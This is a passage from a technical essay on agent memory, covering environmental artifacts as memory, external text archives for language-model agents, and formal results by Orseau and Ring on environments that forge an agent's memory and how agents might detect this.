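A learner with 16 weights per action that saw the shortest path earned more than three times as much reward as one with 64 weights per action that saw no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the first learner had moved some of its memory into the environment. By their definition, an agent does this when it would need more internal capacity to perform as well without the artifact, here the visible path.

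The effect is large, but the experimenters drew the path, so it isn't a record of anything the agent did. One way to tell memory from guidance is to ask whether the thing would look different if the agent's past had been different. The drawn path would look the same, and it would help a newcomer just as much. It reduces how much the agent has to learn about where to go, which this kind of agent has to store in its weights. With or without the path, the agent has no memory of the current trip.

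The other results support this reading. A random path and a set of geometric landmarks don't show the way to the goal, but both helped learners with 64 or more weights, probably by making places easier to tell apart. Taken literally, the formal definition also makes the grid without a path artifactual. Every trip begins in the same place, so any later view that differs from the first one guarantees that the agent has seen the first one.

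The fading trail does pass the test, since it depends on where the agent has been, but its benefit was much smaller. With the trail, only the learner with 256 weights clearly beat a larger learner without one, partly because 400 weights did worse than 256 when neither learner had a trail. At 256 weights, the trail raised the reward by about 11%.

Learners with fewer weights also had a narrower view, so the number of weights doesn't measure memory alone. A learner with 16 weights sees a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, while one with 576 sees the full 24 by 24. A bright line through the middle of a tiny view is especially useful to an agent that can see little else.

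### Records for language-model agents

A language model can use only the text that fits in its context window, but the record of a long task keeps growing. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 218 papers from 2023 to 2025 on memory for language-model agents, and the number of papers rose sharply in 2025. The survey distinguishes internal memory, such as the model's weights, from external memory, such as text records and databases.

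In *MEMEX(RL)*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that stores blocks of text in an external archive when its context window fills up. The agent labels each block and replaces the old conversation with a short summary that lists the labels. Later it can use a label to retrieve the exact text.

They also state when this loses nothing. Let $M_t$ be the full record at step $t$, $\sigma_t$ the summary and $D_t[i]$ the archived block with label $i$. The summary is sufficient if it can pick out a set $g(\sigma_t)$ of at most $B$ blocks such that

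$$\pi^*(\,\cdot \mid M_t) = \mu\big(\,\cdot \mid \sigma_t, \{D_t[i]\}_{i \in g(\sigma_t)}\big)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for an agent that sees the full record, and $\mu$ is some rule that sees only the summary and the chosen blocks. If this holds at every step, an agent that reads at most $B$ blocks per step can do as well as one that sees everything. If summaries have at most 300 tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads) and the agent reads at most five blocks of 1,000 tokens, its working text never exceeds 5,300 tokens.

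The proof is short because it assumes most of its conclusion, namely that the summary identifies everything relevant to the next decision. The result doesn't show how to write such a summary.

Wang and colleagues trained a language model to use this system in simulated households, where it had to find and move objects. Training rewarded success and penalized long contexts, repeated tool calls and badly formed commands. The success rate rose from 24.2% to 85.6%, and the average peak length of the working text fell from 16,934 tokens to 9,634. The trained agent stored material in its archive about three times per task, down from 6.5, and read from it six or seven times, up from about once.

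Both agents had the archive, so the comparison measures the effect of training, not of external memory. Training could also have improved the agent's performance on household tasks in ways unrelated to the archive. The researchers had also altered the tasks to make retrieval necessary. For example, the agent could look around the room only once, so after it removed the resulting list of locations from its context, it could recover the list only from the archive.

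### Finding a record and knowing what it means

A summary of fixed length can't point directly to every block in an archive that keeps growing. A summary of $s$ bits can distinguish at most $2^s$ selections of blocks, and in practice the limit is much lower. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a summary of about 300 tokens has room for the agent's current plan and six labels with their descriptions. In the experiments, the agent was told to copy all earlier labels into each new summary, but the system cut summaries off at 300 tokens.

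An agent can get around this with an index of indexes. If each index block lists 100 others, three reads can find one record among a million. The assumption about summaries doesn't cover such a search within a single step, because it requires the summary alone to pick out every block the agent reads. The agent can spread the search over several steps, but each step takes time, and the index blocks take up room in its context during the search.

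The agent must also decide what to store before it knows what it will need. Wang and colleagues let it either write a block in its own words or mark a passage for the system to copy exactly. A paraphrase takes less space but may leave out a detail the agent needs later, such as the exact name it must type to open a drawer.

Even an exact record can mislead if the world has changed. A note that a knife is on the counter becomes false as soon as the agent picks the knife up, whereas a correct note on a digit of $\pi$ stays correct. The training penalty for repeating a tool call allowed for this by applying only if nothing had changed since the last identical call. To judge whether a note still holds, a later reader needs information such as when the agent wrote it and what the agent has done since.

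The driver's radio has the same weakness, because it records a passed exit only if nothing else turns it on. Suppose it is already on with probability $q$ when he leaves the bar. He then takes the first exit and gets nothing, so his plan is worth $4(1-q)$ on average. This is still better than the 4/3 he gets by choosing at random, as long as $q$ is below 2/3. (The next section considers what happens when someone changes the record on purpose.)

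## Acting when the environment can alter memory

Someone could make the absent-minded driver take the wrong exit by switching on his radio before he leaves the bar. Notes that are sometimes wrong by accident can still help an agent that knows how often they are wrong, but someone who alters a note on purpose can choose the most damaging error. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, study the extreme case, in which the agent's memory is whatever the environment last wrote. Their agents, like AIXI, have unlimited computing power, so none of the agents' failures come from a lack of computation.

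At step $t$ the agent reads its memory $m_t$ and takes an action. The environment then writes the entire next memory, $m_{t+1}$. Orseau and Ring first assume that the memory always looks like a history, a list of actions and observations. The environment can add the latest action and observation to the list or write a different list. The agent's code stays intact, and the agent acts as if its memory were correct.

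### Counterfeit histories

A history is true if the memory has gained exactly one action and one observation per step and the environment has never changed an earlier entry. Otherwise it is counterfeit. Taken literally, this definition lets the environment record an action the agent didn't take, as long as the entry is new. The proofs work only if we rule that out as well.

A history is policy-consistent if each recorded action is the one the agent's policy would choose given the observations recorded before it. A deterministic agent can check this by rerunning its policy on the recorded observations. According to Theorem 1, a history that fails the check is counterfeit.

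The pump operator from the opening section keeps the pump running after one red light and calls for the repair after two. If the logbook shows two red lights followed by "kept running", someone has changed it. But if the first light was red and a forger changes the entry to green, the record is still policy-consistent, because the operator would have kept the pump running after a green light too. When the next light is red, the operator counts one red light instead of two and fails to call for the repair.

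Theorem 2 shows that such changes can go on forever. The environment lets the history grow for, say, ten steps without altering it. It then cuts off the last five entries, changes the last remaining observation, and starts again. No recorded action comes after the changed observation, so the check finds nothing wrong. After 1,100 steps, the environment has altered the memory 100 times, and the agent remembers only 500 steps. The environment can learn about the agent this way by trying an observation, watching the response and then erasing the trial.

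### Agents with a watch

An agent with a watch that the environment can't alter could detect cuts to its memory, because the memory would be too short for the time that had passed. A forged history would then need the right length as well as the right actions.

If the agent had no watch, the environment could maintain two histories by showing them to the agent alternately and recording its real response to each. Both would be policy-consistent, but each would be only half as long as the time that had passed. To forge a full-length history, the environment has to work out how the agent would have acted in a past that never happened. It can't do this by running the agent's program, because the environments in this model are computable and the agents are not, so it can succeed only if the agent's behaviour becomes predictable.

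Orseau and Ring consider three kinds of agent. They call their conclusions statements, not theorems, and support them with arguments because proofs would need more formalism.

A prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it predicts the next observation correctly. If every observation is 0, or every observation is 1, it soon predicts perfectly, and from then on a program can compute its actions. An environment can therefore output zeros without altering the agent's memory until its behaviour in both cases would be predictable, then alternate between giving it a memory in which every observation is 0 and one in which every observation is 1. Each memory has the right length and contains the actions the agent would have taken. The agent's predictions are then wrong at every step, although its memory shows that almost all of them were correct.

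For a reward-seeking agent such as AIXI, the argument relies on an earlier result that these agents stop exploring in some environments and settle into computable behaviour. Forcing the agent to explore may not help, because it must still spend a growing share of its steps collecting rewards, and an environment that can identify those steps can still forge the history. The agent also cannot rely on encrypting its records, because that requires an environment that lets it influence what its memory contains.

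A knowledge-seeking agent prefers observations that rule out as many environments as possible. Orseau and Ring argue that infinitely many changes to its history would break either policy-consistency or agreement with the watch. If the agent's actions were predictable, two environments could differ only in how they respond to actions it never takes, and it would never find out which one it was in. This would contradict a theorem that the agent eventually learns such differences.

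The authors point out a gap in this argument. An environment might be able to turn one consistent history into another by some simple rule, without predicting anything. Swapping all the zeros and ones wouldn't work, because the agent's first action is always the same, but they don't show that every simple rule fails. The theorem also covers only deterministic environments. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau told Muehlhauser that this agent may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever.

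Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers it more realistic to give the agent a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor change. The agent could use it to store keys for message authentication codes, which are short tags calculated from a text and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right tag for an altered text. But an old memory with its old tag would still pass the check, so the agent must also keep a step count or the latest tag in the secure memory. The agent can use the tags to detect that a record has changed, but not to restore it.

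### Why a deterministic agent can earn nothing

Theorem 3 gives a single environment in which every deterministic reward-seeking agent fails. The memory no longer has to look like a history. Let $o_0$ and $o_1$ be memories that come with rewards 0 and 1, respectively. The environment writes $o_0$ after each of the agent's first two actions. From step 3 on, it writes $o_0$ if the agent repeats its action from step 2, and $o_1$ otherwise.

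A deterministic agent reads $o_0$ at step 2 and takes some action $a$. At step 3 it reads $o_0$ again, so it takes $a$ again, and the environment writes $o_0$ once more. This repeats forever, and the agent never earns anything.

Now let the agent choose each action at random, with equal probability for all $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions. From step 3 on, it repeats its earlier action with probability $1/|\mathcal{A}|$ and earns 1 otherwise, so its long-run average reward is

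$$1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

The random agent's average reward is $1 - 1/|\mathcal{A}|$. Orseau and Ring print $1/|\mathcal{A}|$, and Hibbard repeats it, but that is the probability of earning nothing. The two figures agree only when there are two actions. With ten actions, the average is 0.9, not 0.1. The correction strengthens the theorem, since the random agent's advantage grows towards 1 as the number of actions increases, rather than shrinking towards 0.

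The deterministic agent fails because it can't tell step 3 from step 2, much as the driver can't tell his exits apart. One bit of memory that the environment couldn't alter would fix this. The agent would set the bit when it acted at step 2, take a different action whenever the bit was set, and earn 1 at every step from then on.

Hibbard compares the result to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. A player who chooses at random wins half the time, however well the opponent predicts. In Hibbard's experiments, two programs each predicted the other using a table that grew when the program won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered. More frequent random choices made the contest stable. But the agent's random numbers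 must be private, and Hibbard calls the situation hopeless if the agent has nothing that other agents can't see.

Randomizing makes it harder to detect a forged history. If an agent gives every action a positive probability, no recorded action is impossible, so the check in Theorem 1 can't prove that the history was forged. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent should verify its history. It could still use statistics. For example, an agent that takes a certain action 90% of the time but finds it in only 50 of 100 entries has good reason to suspect a forgery.

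### The probability of the present memory

An agent that knows its memory may be false can't assume it knows its past actions or even what time it is. It has only its present memory $m$. To choose well, it needs to know which environments are likely to produce $m$.

Orseau and Ring begin with an agent that only watches. Let $w_q$ be the prior weight of environment $q$, and $q_t$ the memory that $q$ writes at step $t$. Give each step a weight $\gamma_t$, and let $\Gamma$ be the sum of these weights. The probability of finding $m$ at some unknown time is

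$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t:\ q_t = m} \gamma_t$$

An environment that writes $m$ many times contributes more to the total than one that writes it once. Dividing an environment's term by the total gives the probability that the agent is in that environment.

Suppose there are only two possible environments, and the agent's memory reads 111. The frozen environment writes 111 at every step and has a prior weight of 0.2. The counting environment writes 1, then 11, then 111 and so on, and has a prior weight of 0.8. With $\gamma_t = 0.9^{t-1}$, the weights add up to 10, and step 3 has a share of $0.81/10 = 0.081$. Then

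$$P(\text{frozen} \mid 111) = \frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.081} \approx 0.76$$

The counting environment started out four times as probable, but it writes 111 only once. With a reliable watch showing step 3, the agent would learn nothing from the memory, because both environments write 111 at that step, and the frozen one's probability would stay at 0.2. Suppose a bet costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the next memory is 1111. The agent with the watch values the payout at 0.8 and accepts, while the agent without it values it at about 0.24 and refuses.

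### What the discount assumes

The agent needs some discount because it can't give infinitely many steps equal positive probabilities that add up to 1. But the answer depends heavily on which discount it uses. In the example, changing the discount from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the probability of the frozen environment to 0.67, and changing it to 0.99 raises that probability to 0.96.

Orseau and Ring take these weights from the agent's utility calculation, where they measure how much the agent cares about rewards at different times. This is hard to justify, since an impatient agent has no more reason to think that it is early. They also suggest $\gamma_t = 2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $t$, as the closest possible approximation to equal weights. If the environments also have universal prior weights, the frozen and counting environments give a row of $L$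 ones about the same probability, because $L$ takes about as many bits to describe as part of the environment's program as it does as the date.

In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, Leuenberger (2014) studies a related case in which a mind doesn't know its position in a sequence of mental states. If the positions have universal prior weights, the total probability of a state equals its own universal prior probability, up to a constant factor. This is because a program for the sequence and a program for the position can be combined into a program for the state, and any program for the state can also be used to specify a sequence and a position. The result supports Orseau and Ring's first guess that the probability of a memory is about $2^{-K(m)}$, but a constant factor can still be large enough to change a decision.

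*Law without law* (2017) presents another theory that starts from an observer's present state and allows for erased memories. In this theory, only results that are the same for every choice of universal machine count as predictions. Under a similar rule for discounts, the agent in the example would have no definite probability.

### Adding the agent's own actions

An agent that acts also has to consider how its actions led to its present memory. This could lead to an infinite regress. To evaluate an action, the agent has to predict what it will do after reading its next memory. At that point it won't know its past, so it will have to consider every past that could have led to that memory, including what it would have done in each.

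Orseau and Ring avoid the regress by treating all sequences of past actions as equally likely. If $N_{q,t}(m)$ is the number of sequences of $t$ actions after which $q$ writes $m$, then

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_t \gamma_t\, \frac{N_{q,t}(m)}{|\mathcal{A}|^t}$$

This ignores what the agent knows about its own policy. Suppose a "copycat" environment writes the agent's past actions into the agent's memory, and each action is either 0 or 1. Only one of the $2^{20}$ possible sequences of 20 actions produces a memory of 20 ones, so the formula multiplies this environment's contribution by about one in a million. But an agent that always takes action 1 is certain to produce that memory. The check in Theorem 1 relied on this kind of self-knowledge.

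No computer can calculate these probabilities exactly if the agent considers every computable environment. The agent can only approach them, as with the limiting prices of a logical inductor, because it can't always tell whether a program will ever write its next memory. To act optimally, it would also have to find the best randomized policy against all these environments at once. The problem is uncomputable even when memory is intact. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that a program may not even be able to approach AIXI's exact choices through a series of guesses.

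Orseau and Ring suggest that there may be no perfect, canonical way to assign probabilities to memories.

### Making the agent's computation part of the environment

So far, we have assumed that the environment cannot change the agent's code and that a computer with unlimited resources, outside the environment, runs that code. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops both assumptions.

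They first let the environment rewrite the agent's code as well as its memory. Then for any agent, some environment gives that agent a reward of 0 at every step and gives every other agent 1. So no agent can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run.

They then let the environment run the code too, so it also determines how much computing the agent can do. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents, at step $t$, of the part of the world that counts as the agent, including its code and memory. The expected value of what follows is

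$$V(\pi_1 \ldots \pi_{t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_1 \ldots \pi_{t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_1 \ldots \pi_t) + V(\pi_1 \ldots \pi_t)\big]$$

where $u$ is the utility function and $\rho$ gives the probability of what the world turns the agent into next. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ of at most $l$ bits with the highest $V(\pi_1)$. Actions and observations no longer appear separately. The designer makes the only choice, at the start, and everything afterwards follows from how the world works.

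One of their examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The agent starts as a square of $l$ cells and earns 1 at each step as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial square needs ways to avoid them.

This theory needs no separate rule for protecting memory. Suppose one program earns 1 per step but has a 10% chance of being overwritten after each step, which ends its earnings. Another spends effort protecting itself, which cuts the risk to 1% but lowers its earnings to 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the unprotected program is worth $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.9) \approx 9.2$ and the protected one $0.5/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99) \approx 25.1$. With a discount factor of 0.5, the unprotected program is worth more, about 1.8 compared with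 1.0.

The theory also covers cases where an agent's thinking affects the world. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a box from which an agent can take one prize, or all ten if it first does a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent's computing gives off too much heat. Here $\rho$ can include that heat, whereas a model that keeps the agent's computation outside the environment cannot.

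The main objection is that the theory doesn't specify $\rho$. Soares points out that the designer has to supply a distribution that already expresses our beliefs about the world, so the definition gives little guidance on how an embedded agent should form such beliefs. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the theory seems to capture every problem of being part of the environment, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau said that critics who found the framework too difficult should blame the real world. This is a fair reply to complaints about difficulty, but it doesn't answer Soares's objection.

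Soares adds that limiting the environments an agent considers doesn't solve the problem. An agent that goes through every environment that runs for at most $t$ steps per turn takes more than $t$ steps itself, so it gives probability zero to any world that could contain it. To avoid this, it would have to reason under logical uncertainty about environments it can't compute.
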